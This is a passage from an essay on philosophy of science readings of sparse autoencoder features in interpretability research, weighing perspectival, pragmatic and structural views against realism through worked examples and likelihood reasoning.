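# What evidence would favour a perspectival, pragmatic or structural reading of neural network features

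## Features and the three middle positions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Most researchers in the field describe those parts as "features". A language model might have one feature for French text, another for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for punctuation. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether networks really have features, and in what sense. One extreme view is that every network has a single correct list of features, which better methods will eventually recover. The opposite view is that features are only a convenient way for researchers to describe networks, and correspond to nothing inside the networks themselves.

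Philosophy of science offers three positions in between. A perspectival reading treats a claim about features as true relative to the method that produced it. A pragmatic reading judges the claim relative to a purpose. A structural reading mostly drops claims about individual features and keeps claims about the relations among the network's internal states.

### Activations, dictionaries and latents

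A language model splits text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called the activation. Three numbers fix a point in space, and the arrow from zero to that point has a length and a direction. Activations in real models have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the same idea applies. Much current work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions, so that the more strongly a network represents punctuation, the further the activation lies along the "punctuation" direction.

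The single numbers are often hard to interpret, because many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

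f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

Here x is the activation. The encoder, on the first line, determines which of the SAE's units are active and how strongly, and the decoder, on the second line, maps them back into the original space (*Llama Scope*, 2024). The encoder compares x with each unit, adds an offset b, and applies a function σ that sets weak or negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its unit's direction (a column of D) and adds the results to a constant c, producing x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training rewards a close copy and penalises the use of many units at once. Some designs instead allow a fixed number of active units per token.

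An SAE's dictionary is the set of directions it learns. A latent is one unit of the SAE, consisting of its direction and the rule for when it is active.

In a toy example, the activation is (3, 4, 2) and the dictionary has four latents. For simplicity, the encoder compares the activation with each latent's own direction by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products, and the constant c is zero.

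| Latent | Direction | Match with (3, 4, 2) | Offset | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |

Latent 4 matches the input slightly, but the offset pushes its value below zero and σ sets it to zero. Two latents remain, and the decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The copy is perfect here, but real SAEs leave a remainder.

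*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) explores a real dictionary of 36,864 latents, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the small language model SmolLM2. Marcílio-Jr and Eler ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and collected the 16 contexts in which each latent was most active. A second language model then wrote a short description of what those contexts had in common. Latent 12378 is active on full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences, while latent 22970 covers a wider range of sentence-boundary markers.

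### From a latent to a feature

Latent 12378 exists in one trained SAE and is active on full stops, which anyone with the files can check. Saying that SmolLM2 itself has a feature for the ends of sentences is a further claim, about a different network. Research papers often use "feature" both for an SAE latent and for something in the model itself.

The word "feature" has a second ambiguity, because it can refer to the vehicle of a representation or to its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows this distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal thing that carries the information, and the content is what the information is about. A direction in SmolLM2's activations would be a vehicle, and "the sentence ends here" would be its content. A researcher can identify the vehicle correctly and still be wrong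 about its content. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, avoids this ambiguity by calling any subspace of a network's representation space a feature and treating its meaning as an open empirical question.

Reconstructing an activation accurately does not determine how to divide it, so the step from latent to feature needs an argument. The activation (3, 4, 2) is also 3 × (1, 0, 0) plus roughly 4.47 × (0, 0.894, 0.447), which again takes two active latents. A dictionary with a latent pointing straight at (3, 4, 2) would need only one. All of these reconstructions are accurate. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the usual SAE result as evidence for a sparse description that reconstructs the training data well, but say it does not yet establish that the description is the only one.

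### Plain realism and instrumentalism

Plain realism holds that one division of a network into features is correct. Williams and colleagues collect examples of researchers who talk this way, some seeking the "ground truth network features" and others hoping to carve networks at their joints. A complete list of these features would let an auditor check for dangerous ones and perhaps even establish that a model will never lie. Citing Lewis Smith, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this plan seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition of the network.

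The strongest form of the presupposition is what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. It claims that everything a network computes with takes the form of directions, and that each direction stands for a single thing people can understand in isolation. If both claims hold, a large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the network. Plain realism requires less, since a network could have one correct list of features whose entries no human could understand.

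Both claims are doubtful. Researchers have found many directions that track recognisable concepts, but that does not show that a network contains nothing else. It is also unclear what counts as a single, simple concept. "Dog" could be simple or a compound of the breeds, and the right unit could be "punctuation", "sentence boundary" or "full stop". Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining three colour directions with three shape directions. A large dictionary may then hold nine latents, one for each pairing, where the network uses six directions. Training encourages this, as Bussmann and colleagues explain, because representing a red triangle takes one active latent if the two concepts are combined and two if they are separate. Some internal variables may work like a loop counter in a program, which matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the text. Some knowledge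 may also not be stored explicitly. A chess program that prefers one move after a search two hundred moves deep need not store a reason for preferring it.

Realism still has a serious defence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which starts from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose that a dictionary of M directions can rewrite every activation exactly, with at most K directions active at a time. Suppose also that the directions are distinct enough for the active ones to be recovered, and that the inputs are varied enough to activate every combination. Then any other exact dictionary of the same size and sparsity contains the same directions, perhaps in a different order. No exact rival can use fewer active directions per input, and a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

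This partly answers the worry about (3, 4, 2). A single activation can be split in countless ways, but there is far less freedom when the same short list must work for every activation. The result does not cover larger dictionaries that use K directions per input, and it is entirely conditional on its premise. Peng and colleagues say that it does not prove that such "atomic" features exist, and that one could take a conclusion this strong as a reason to doubt the premise.

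The other main argument for realism comes from the general philosophy of science. The no-miracles argument holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) says most philosophers consider this the most powerful argument for realism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts it to neural networks. Adding a direction to a model's activations can make the model refuse requests, and it would be odd if that worked so well while the direction matched nothing in the model. The standard reply is that nobody knows how often false theories also succeed, and without this base rate we can't judge how much a success supports a theory. For features, the base rate is how often a direction that we have no particular reason to call a feature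 would have the same effect.

Instrumentalists do not claim that their theories are true. In the older version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, theoretical terms do not refer to anything. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism instead takes talk of electrons literally, but holds that accepting a theory requires only believing that it gets the observable facts right, and leaves open whether the rest is true. An instrumentalist about SmolLM2 would call latent 12378 a handy summary of some patterns in the activations, without claiming that the model contains anything it stands for. A plain realist would say that SmolLM2 has a sentence-end feature, that latent 12378 captures it, and that any good enough method would find it again.

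The analogy with electrons is imperfect, since every weight and activation in a neural network can be inspected. It is unclear which way of grouping those numbers, if any, reflects the network more than the choices of the person doing the grouping. Realism about features is therefore the claim that some groupings are privileged, and it can be false even when every measurement is exact.

A middle position is attractive because there is evidence against both extremes. Interventions on features often work, which is hard to reconcile with the view that features are mere summaries. But Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only 30% of their latents on the largest model tested, which is evidence against a single list of features. Philosophers of science had earlier faced a similar problem with theories that predicted well but later turned out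 to be wrong about what exists.

### The perspectival reading

Ronald Giere gave perspectivism about science its modern form in 2006 by comparing scientific knowledge to colour vision. The colour a person sees depends on the surface, the light and the person's retina, so colour-blind and colour-sighted people see the same apple differently, and neither view is independent of a perspective. Massimi (2017), in *Perspectivism*, explains how Giere extended the comparison to measurement, where every result depends on both the object and the apparatus with its settings, and then to models and whole theories.

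Giere's example from brain imaging, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, is closer to the case of neural networks. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan detects gamma rays to show its activity. The images differ because the instruments respond to different things, but both show the same brain. Giere holds that truth claims are always relative to a perspective, so he rejects the step from "according to this reliable instrument, the world is roughly like this" to "the world is roughly like this".

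Giere would say of the example, "According to this SAE, trained in this way on these activations, SmolLM2 has a feature for the ends of sentences." For him, the reference to the SAE and its training is part of the claim, and no version without it would be better.

Michela Massimi, the other leading perspectivist, takes truth to be correspondence with the way the world is, according to a review of her book *Perspectival Realism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For her, only the justification of a claim depends on a perspective. Her realism concerns phenomena that are "modally robust", meaning that they could turn up under a range of different experiments, theories and models. On this view, SmolLM2 would register the ends of sentences as a matter of fact, while our grounds for saying so would come from this SAE and would improve if a quite different method led to the same conclusion.

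Perspectivism is hard to keep distinct from both instrumentalism and realism. Its defenders often say that different models give partial images of one target, which can eventually combine into a coherent whole. Margaret Morrison objects that nuclear physics has some thirty models of the atomic nucleus that contradict one another and have never combined. If a physicist simply picks whichever model is useful for the task, perspectivism has become instrumentalism. The review of Massimi's book raises the opposite problem, concluding that her view is realist only in so far as it is not perspectival. Both problems also arise for features. If the views from different methods never fit together, calling a feature "relative to a method" adds little to calling it "useful to whoever uses the method", and if they fit together completely, the combined picture looks like the plain realist's list of features.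 The perspectival reading considered here takes its idea of truth from Giere, and its demand for partial views of a single network from those who hope to combine such views.

Interpretability researchers sometimes talk like Giere without citing him. Joshi and colleagues write that "different probing methods—like different tools—reveal different structure". They illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. The example is fairly realist, however, because the magnetised filing was already magnetised before anyone tested it.

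### The pragmatic reading

Pragmatists begin from what people can do. In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), Chang rejects the kind of realism on which theories correspond to an ultimate reality and replaces it with "activist realism", a commitment to do whatever can actually be done to improve knowledge. The central notion is operational coherence, which means roughly that the steps of an activity fit together and achieve its aim. In the chapter *Reality* (2022), Chang defines an entity as real to the extent that people can carry out coherent activities that rely significantly on its existence and properties. The next chapter, *Truth* (2022), treats propositions in much the same way.

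Reality in this sense comes in degrees and varies by domain, so different things can be real in different practices. In an earlier talk, *If you can spray phlogiston, is it real?* (2017), Chang discusses phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Chang argues that people should, and usually do, count what a concept refers to as real if the concept plays a significant role in a coherent system of practice.

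A pragmatist of this kind would say that latent 12378 is real to the extent that we can use it to do things, such as find sentence boundaries or make the model write longer sentences. On this view, it may be real enough for the first use but not the second.

The pragmatic reading differs from instrumentalism partly in attitude, but also somewhat in substance. An activity can fail however much the researcher wants it to succeed, so a latent that supports many activities has passed tests it could have failed, depending on the network. Chang treats that as contact with reality, in the only sense of "reality" worth having. An instrumentalist sees the same successes and draws no conclusion about what is in the network. The obvious objection to the pragmatic reading is that these successes need explaining, and that the latent may work because it matches something in the network. Operational coherence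 is compatible with that explanation. The pragmatic reading goes beyond Chang's definition by adding that, once the purposes are specified, there is no further fact about which features are the right ones.

Of the three readings, interpretability researchers voice the pragmatic one most openly. Paulo and Belrose conclude that people should regard the output of an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not as a complete and universal list of features. Williams and colleagues compare networks with organisms, which biologists study as ecosystems, organs, cells or molecules without asking which level is the true one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Joshi and colleagues describe a broader turn to "pragmatic interpretability" in 2025, in which researchers work towards measurable proxies instead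 of explanations of a model's internals. They cite van Fraassen, the American pragmatist John Dewey and Chang as forerunners. Van Fraassen is agnostic about unobservable things, while Chang calls himself a realist, and the use of "pragmatic" in this literature often leaves open which view is meant. For example, an instrumentalist could equally well use Paulo and Belrose's phrase.

### The structural reading

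John Worrall introduced structural realism into the current debate in 1989 with a case from nineteenth-century optics. Augustin Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, which filled all of space. From this he derived equations for how much light a surface reflects and lets through. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field, a very different sort of thing, but kept Fresnel's equations unchanged. Fresnel had correctly described how light's quantities depend on one another, even though he was wrong about what light is. In Worrall's words, "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". He proposed that we believe successful theories' claims about structure and suspend judgement on their claims about the nature of things.

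On this account, even the phlogiston theory described a pattern of relations that survived when chemists abandoned phlogiston itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory both treat burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse.

James Ladyman pointed out in 1998 that Worrall's proposal could mean two things. The epistemic version holds that there may well be objects with natures of their own, but that science can discover only the relations among them. The ontic version, which Ladyman favours, holds that structure is what fundamentally exists. Ontic structural realists disagree about how much room this leaves for objects.

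In a neural network, the relevant relations are those among activations, such as how far apart they are. If a full stop has the activation (3, 4, 2) and a comma has (3, 4, 0), the two are 2 units apart whichever dictionary someone uses to describe them. An epistemic structuralist would say that SmolLM2 separates the ends of sentences from other tokens, and may have one true direction for doing so, but that we can learn only how these activations relate to the others. An ontic structuralist would say that there is a pattern of distances in which sentence ends have a place, and that latent 12378 is one of many equally good directions for describing it. The structural reading discussed here is closer to the ontic view, since it treats the choice of individual directions as largely a convention. Any such view has to specify which relations count, because otherwise, as the mathematician Max Newman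 objected, claims about pure structure risk being almost empty.

Explicit structural realism is rarer in machine learning than pragmatism. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) cites Worrall and Henri Poincaré in arguing that learning should aim at relations, laws and mechanisms rather than objects or predictions. That thesis is about what a model should learn about the world, and it leaves open what an interpreter can learn about the model. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) sorted five well-known papers by their implicit philosophy and found no structural realists. Three of the five treated structure as something that people impose for their own purposes. This is weak evidence about the views of people who work on features, because only one person did the sorting and the papers were about explainability in general, with none on SAEs.

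Joshi and colleagues, who also compared methods to tools, come closer to Worrall's position. They argue that evidence about a network usually narrows the possible explanations to a set that no available test can tell apart, and that such a result is about the structure that can be recovered, "not about what entities exist".

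## What each reading predicts, and what makes an observation count

Suppose two research groups apply different methods to the same network. Hardly any latent in one group's dictionary matches a latent in the other's, but the two dictionaries share many subspaces. (A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a given set of directions, so two different pairs of directions can span the same plane.) A structuralist would probably count this result as support. But a perspectivist could say that each method gave a partial view of the network, and a pragmatist could say that neither dictionary was ever the correct one. Since all three can explain the result afterwards, we need to ask how strongly each would have expected it.

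An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the observation does not favour either hypothesis.

### An illustrative calculation

The table below uses invented numbers. The three readings start with equal probabilities, and the result is the one just described, in which subspaces are shared but latents are not.

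| Reading | Prior | Probability of the result | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.50 |
| Perspectival | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.31 |
| Pragmatic | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.19 |

The structural reading gets a likelihood of 0.8 because it more or less predicts this result. A perspectivist expects two methods to disagree, but could just as well expect them to find different subspaces. A pragmatist has no particular reason to expect shared subspaces. Dividing each product of prior and likelihood by the total of the products, 0.533, gives the posteriors.

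The result raises the probability of the structural reading from one in three to one in two, a real but modest gain. No reading can gain from both outcomes, so the structural reading would have become less probable if the result had not occurred. The probability of that outcome is 0.2 under the structural reading, 0.5 under the perspectival and 0.7 under the pragmatic. The posteriors would then have been 0.14, 0.36 and 0.50, making the pragmatic reading the most probable.

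These posteriors assume that one of the three readings is right. Suppose we add plain realism, which gives the result a probability of 0.1, and instrumentalism, which gives it 0.3, and again start with equal priors. The posteriors are then 0.40 for the structural reading, 0.25 for the perspectival, 0.15 each for the pragmatic and instrumentalist readings, and 0.05 for plain realism. The experiment does not separate the pragmatic reading from instrumentalism, because both gave the result the same probability.

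The calculation also treats the readings as mutually exclusive, but only their strict forms are. Someone who thinks the choice of directions is a convention may well choose them for their usefulness, and would then be a structuralist about the network and a pragmatist about dictionaries. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but it is still worth asking which reading makes a result more likely, and roughly by how much, because sometimes the result is equally likely on all of them.

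### Success and the no-miracles argument

The no-miracles argument is also about likelihoods. Its premise is that a theory's success is probable if the theory is roughly true and very improbable if it is not. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi apply the argument twice in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the no-miracles argument to the networks themselves. They argue that networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. They conclude that a successful network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

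The argument applies secondly to researchers' explanations of a network. Suppose an explanation predicts the activations at every layer very well, and the activations qualify as representations. This means that they carry information about some property, that the network uses this information, and that an intervention can make the network treat an input without the property as if it had it. It would then be another miracle if the explanation did not resemble the ur-explanation at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that we should be realists about features, and that the ur-explanation is unique.

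An explanation's predictive success is some evidence against instrumentalism, but much weaker evidence that its features are the uniquely correct ones. A dictionary that captures the right subspaces can predict the activations well whichever directions it uses within them, so a structuralist expects success too. The likelihood ratio between plain realism and the structural reading for "this explanation predicts well" may therefore be close to 1.

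The argument also depends on how demanding the tests are. If 10 of 100 candidate explanations are right, and a test passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, then 9 right explanations and 18 wrong ones pass. An explanation that passes is therefore twice as likely to be wrong as right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede in a footnote that their conclusion may need much stronger tests than the ones researchers actually run.

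### Predictions that can fail

A perspectivist makes a more specific prediction by claiming that we can use each method's assumptions to work out where the methods' results will differ. Saying only that different methods give different results predicts almost nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give SAEs as an example. Anyone who trains an SAE assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. Some popular designs keep only the strongest latents for each input, or ignore any activity below a threshold, which adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

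A method that drops this last assumption should therefore find extra features, most of them weak but influential. The perspectival reading loses support if the extra features are no weaker than the rest, or if changing the seed changes the dictionary as much as changing the method does, because the assumptions would then not explain the disagreement.

The disagreement must also be real. *Putting Realism in Perspectivism* (Votsis, 2012) points out that two descriptions of different aspects of a system can both be true, so they pose no problem for a realist. Even descriptions that contradict each other may differ only in notation. If we swap the words "electron" and "positron" throughout a physical theory, the new version contradicts the old one but describes the same world. Likewise, two feature dictionaries really disagree only if no simple translation turns one into the other.

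The pragmatic reading predicts that the ranking of decompositions will change with the purpose. Someone who wants to make crude changes to a network's behaviour can accept a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that "there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network" and that one can only interpret it at a given scale of precision. They add that one must also choose how to measure precision, and that this choice too reflects the interpreter's values.

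If one decomposition came first on every reasonable task, that would count strongly against the pragmatic reading. A ranking that changed from task to task would be only moderate evidence for it, because realists also accept that a true description can be inconvenient for some tasks. The evidence would be stronger if researchers fixed the tasks in advance and found that a decomposition's rank on some of them did not predict its rank on the others. A realist would expect the decomposition closest to the truth to have at least some general advantage.

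The structural reading predicts that relations among activations will agree where latents do not, and that the choice of axes within a subspace will not matter. The toy dictionary in the previous section had latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), which span the same plane as the ordinary axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The point (3, 4, 0) lies 3 and 4 units along the ordinary axes, but 5 and 0 units along the latents. The point (3, 0, 0) lies 3 and 0 units along the ordinary axes, but 1.8 and 2.4 units along the latents. Each pair of axes gives the sparser description of one of the two points, but the distance between the points is 4 units in both descriptions.

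A structuralist holds that no pair of axes for the plane is more correct than another. This would be wrong if the network's later layers treated one direction in the plane differently from the others. To test this, an experimenter could steer along a latent's direction, then along other directions in the same plane with the same strength. If the latent's direction regularly had one distinct effect and the others had a mixture of effects, the choice of axes would matter.

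The next table extends these predictions to the main kinds of study and includes plain realism and instrumentalism as rivals. A cautious instrumentalist need not predict anything here, so the table uses a stricter version, which holds that latents summarise the activations used to train them and have no further significance.

| Study | Plain realism | Perspectival | Pragmatic | Structural | Instrumentalism |
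|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Good runs find the same latents | Most latents return, as the method is the same | Latents may differ if the runs are equally useful | Latents differ, subspaces return | Runs fit equally well and need share nothing else |
| Different methods | Better methods converge on one list | Differences follow from each method's assumptions | No method is best for every purpose | Latents differ, relations agree | Methods agree only in how well they fit |
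| Larger dictionaries | The list fills up and then stops growing | Latents split where the training rule rewards it | The best size depends on the task | Latents split or merge, subspaces stay | Fit improves, latents change freely |
| Other networks | Features match if the networks learned the same things | The degree of match depends on the method | A match matters if it lets work carry over | Relations match better than latents | Shared training data explains any match |
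| Fine-tuning | Each feature clearly stays, changes or goes | The changes found depend on the dictionary used | An old dictionary is good while it still does its job | Relations outlast individual directions | Old latents fail on new kinds of activation |
| Interventions | An effect reappears in every good decomposition | Effects carry over between methods with similar assumptions | The best direction depends on the desired effect | Effects depend on the subspace, not the axis | Latents do no better than arbitrary directions |
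| Usefulness | One decomposition is best overall | Each method does best where its assumptions hold | The ranking changes with the purpose | Dictionaries with the same subspaces do equally well | Latents help to summarise, but not with new tasks |

Some rows are better tests than others. Plain realism about one network implies very little about another, so a mismatch between two networks is only weak evidence against it. The usefulness row barely distinguishes the perspectival reading from the pragmatic one, since both predict that rankings will change. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to vary the purpose while keeping the data the same, and check whether the methods' assumptions alone could have predicted which method would rank first.

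### Chakravartty's dilemma

One objection to the perspectival reading is that it is not a stable position. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, defines a perspectival fact as one that is true only relative to a perspective. Perspectivists hold that we know only facts of this kind. This could be because other facts exist but we cannot know them, or because there are no other facts.

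Perspectives alone do not support either claim. A Mercator map shows the shapes of countries fairly well but distorts their sizes, while a Peters map does the reverse. We can say this only because the countries have shapes and sizes that do not depend on any map. The fact that an instrument detects only part of its target doesn't support either claim, because what it shows about that part can still be true.

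Conflicting models are a harder case. Physicists treat water as a continuous fluid to explain waves, and as a swarm of particles to explain how a dye spreads. Chakravartty answers that models describe dispositions, the ways in which a thing behaves under different conditions. For example, salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt, and both facts are true from every perspective. Perspectivism then becomes ordinary realism about dispositions. If the perspectivist instead insists that each perspective creates its own facts, incompatible theories create incompatible worlds, and Chakravartty doubts that anyone can make this coherent.

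The first half of the dilemma is especially strong for neural networks. "This SAE, trained in this way, has a latent for the ends of sentences" is true for everyone, and so is the wider claim that SmolLM2's activations produce such a latent under that kind of training. We can already inspect the weights and activations that give rise to a latent, whereas salt was soluble long before chemists could explain why.

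Massimi (2012), in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, replies that Chakravartty has not explained how we come to know about dispositions. Suppose a physicist trusts an electrometer because its readings match the electric charge, and believes in the charge because of the readings. This is circular, and repeating the measurement doesn't help. The physicist has to check the wiring and calibrate the meter, and is justified in believing the result only as part of a larger body of beliefs about the equipment. Massimi therefore treats justification as perspectival, but not truth. Anyone who trusts an SAE because it finds sensible features, and then believes in the features because the SAE found them, risks the same circularity.

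This is a good reply, but it gives up Giere's claim that truth is relative to a perspective. Mazviita Chirimuuta's answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to compare scientific knowledge to touch instead of sight, because touching something is an interaction that can change it. A model that results from such an interaction is neither a mirror of its target nor a mere tool. Critics respond that some sciences, such as parts of astronomy, do not interact with their objects in this way. Training an SAE is more like astronomy, since it leaves the network unchanged, while steering fits Chirimuuta's account better because it intervenes on the network's activations.

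Chakravartty's argument refutes the claim that truths about features are true only for users of a particular method, but it does not establish plain realism. A network can be disposed to yield one set of latents under one method and a different set under another, without either set being the correct one. The argument also does not undermine the prediction that methods disagree where their assumptions differ, whether the person making it is called a perspectivist or a realist.

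### Newman's objection

The structural reading has the opposite weakness, in that it can be true too easily. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we can know the structure of the external world but not the intrinsic nature of what has that structure. Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge is almost worthless.

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define a structure as a set of objects and some relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair off their objects so that related objects are always paired with related objects. Three people of different heights, ordered by "taller than", have the same structure as three books of different prices, ordered by "more expensive than". We get the abstract structure by ignoring whether the relation was about height or price.

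Newman argued that any collection with enough members has any abstract structure we like. Votsis (2003) sets out the proof in *Is Structure Not Enough?*. We pair each object in the desired structure with a member of the collection, and define a new relation that holds between two members exactly when the original relation holds between their partners. This always works, so from the fact that some relation on the collection has this structure, we learn only that the collection is large enough.

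Suppose, for example, that a language model's activations for a full stop and a comma are close together, while its activation for the word "cat" is far from both. If any relation counts, another network has the same structure even if its weights are random, because we can define a relation that holds between its activations for the full stop and the comma and nothing else.

To avoid the problem, a structuralist has to name the relation in advance. For example, the prediction "The full stop will be closer to the comma than to 'cat', measured by straight-line distance at layer 12" can fail. But its success would be only weak evidence. If the distances were random, the full stop and the comma would be the closest of the three pairs a third of the time, so a serious test needs many more items and a baseline for chance agreement.

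Naming the relation was a serious concession for Russell because it meant knowing more than structure, as he admitted in a letter to Newman. Votsis thinks Russell conceded too much. We can work out that 133 and 123 make 256 without looking at the world, but we still learn something about two piles of objects when we count them and find 256. In the same way, a structure we discover by experiment can be informative even though set theory guarantees that some relation has it. This seems right, but the experiment is informative because it measures a particular relation. A structuralist about neural networks can accept that more easily than Russell could, since the activations are observable and anyone can measure the distances between them.

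A structuralist still has to choose which relation to name, and exact distances are partly a matter of convention too. Suppose we multiply the third number of every activation by ten and adjust the next layer to divide it by ten. The outputs stay the same, but the distance between a full stop at (3, 4, 2) and a comma at (3, 4, 0) grows from 2 units to 20. The structuralist therefore needs to show that the chosen relation makes a difference to what the network does.

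The structure we attribute to a system can also depend on what we count as its objects. Votsis discusses an example from Roman Frigg, who describes the tetrahedral methane molecule in two ways. One takes the four corners as objects and the six edges as relations between them, and the other takes the edges as objects. The two structures are not isomorphic, and Frigg concludes that methane has no single structure. Votsis answers that chemistry gives us reason to treat the corners as the objects, because the hydrogen atoms are there. Interpretability has no comparable background theory for deciding whether the objects should be activations, latents or whole subspaces.

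### Attitudes or hypotheses

A more radical objection is that the three readings are attitudes rather than hypotheses, so people choose them for their convenience or appeal and no observation could count against them. A perspectivist, a pragmatist and a structuralist could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what to call real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can accept the same data and statistics but interpret them differently because they start from different theories.

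Rudolf Carnap held a view of this sort. Once we adopt a language for talking about numbers or particles, we can ask whether a certain particle exists and find out by experiment. In his view, the question of whether there "really" are particles, apart from any such language, has no factual content, and we can only sensibly ask whether the language is convenient. A follower of Carnap would let us ask whether a dictionary has a latent for full stops, but would dismiss the question of whether features exist.

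Votsis agrees that we always have to use some language, but denies that all languages are therefore equally good. If every adequate description of gravity ends up with something like an inverse-square law, that is a reason to think the law reflects the world and not just our choice of words. Chakravartty's later work describes such disputes as differences of "stance", but Kareem Khalifa, in notes on that work, suggests that the parties may just hold different beliefs about something that is very hard to find out.

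The objection is correct about the loosest forms of these readings, since someone can call features "useful" or "perspectival" whatever an experiment shows. But a reading that fits every possible outcome equally well has to spread its probability evenly across them, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If an experiment has ten possible outcomes, such a reading gives each a probability of 0.1. A rival that gives one outcome a probability of 0.8 risks being wrong, but if that outcome occurs, the likelihood ratio is eight to one in the rival's favour.

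Evidence can therefore bear on the looser attitudes only through the sharpened predictions. A structuralist whose predictions fail can still emphasise relations, but can no longer cite the experiments as support.

### When the instrument may be at fault

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that scientists derive even precise predictions from a hypothesis together with many assumptions about their equipment. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but scientists can't deduce which from the failure alone.

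In 1897, for example, J. J. Thomson concluded that cathode rays consisted of negatively charged particles, based on how the rays bent in a magnetic field and the charge they delivered. According to Massimi, this inference assumed, among other things, that the electrometer worked, that the field was strong enough to bend the rays, and that the glowing spot on the glass was a reliable guide to the angle. If the spot had not moved, Thomson could have concluded that the field was too weak.

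An experiment on features depends on many such assumptions. The SAE may not have trained long enough, the text sample may have been too narrow, or the researchers may have set the threshold for a "match" between latents too high. Defenders of each reading can excuse a failed prediction by blaming a different assumption. A realist can blame poor training when latents fail to match, a structuralist can blame the similarity measure when relations fail to match, and a pragmatist can say that a benchmark did not capture the real purpose.

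Doubts about the SAE can weaken the evidence from a failed prediction far more than the evidence from a successful one, as a second invented example shows. Suppose that, if the SAE is sound, two dictionaries will agree with probability 0.9 on one reading and 0.3 on its rival. If the SAE is faulty, the probability is 0.2 on either reading. With a sound SAE, a failure to agree favours the rival by 0.7 to 0.1, or seven to one. But if there is a 40% chance that the SAE is faulty, the probability of failure becomes 0.74 on the rival and 0.38 on the first reading, and the ratio falls to about two to one. Agreement favours the first reading by three to one with a sound SAE, and the same 40% chance of a fault lowers that ratio only to about 2.4 to one.

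Researchers can test the instrument separately by building artificial activations from directions they chose and checking whether the SAE recovers them. They can also repeat the comparison with a different measure. Votsis proposes two minimum standards for any source of evidence: it should give similar results in similar circumstances, and its results should help us predict and interact with the world. A method that finds different latents each time fails the first standard as a source of evidence about individual latents, though the subspaces it finds might still meet it.

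An excuse can also commit a realist to a prediction. If they blame poor training for two runs finding different latents, they should expect better training to make the latents more similar.

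## Repeating one method with different random seeds

The simplest test of that prediction is to train the same SAE twice with different random seeds. The seed sets the random numbers that training starts from and gradually adjusts. If the two runs differ only in the seed, any difference between their dictionaries cannot be due to the network, the text, the dictionary size or the training rule.

### Matching the latents of two runs

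An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run may be unrelated to latent 500 in another. Researchers compare the latents' directions instead, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

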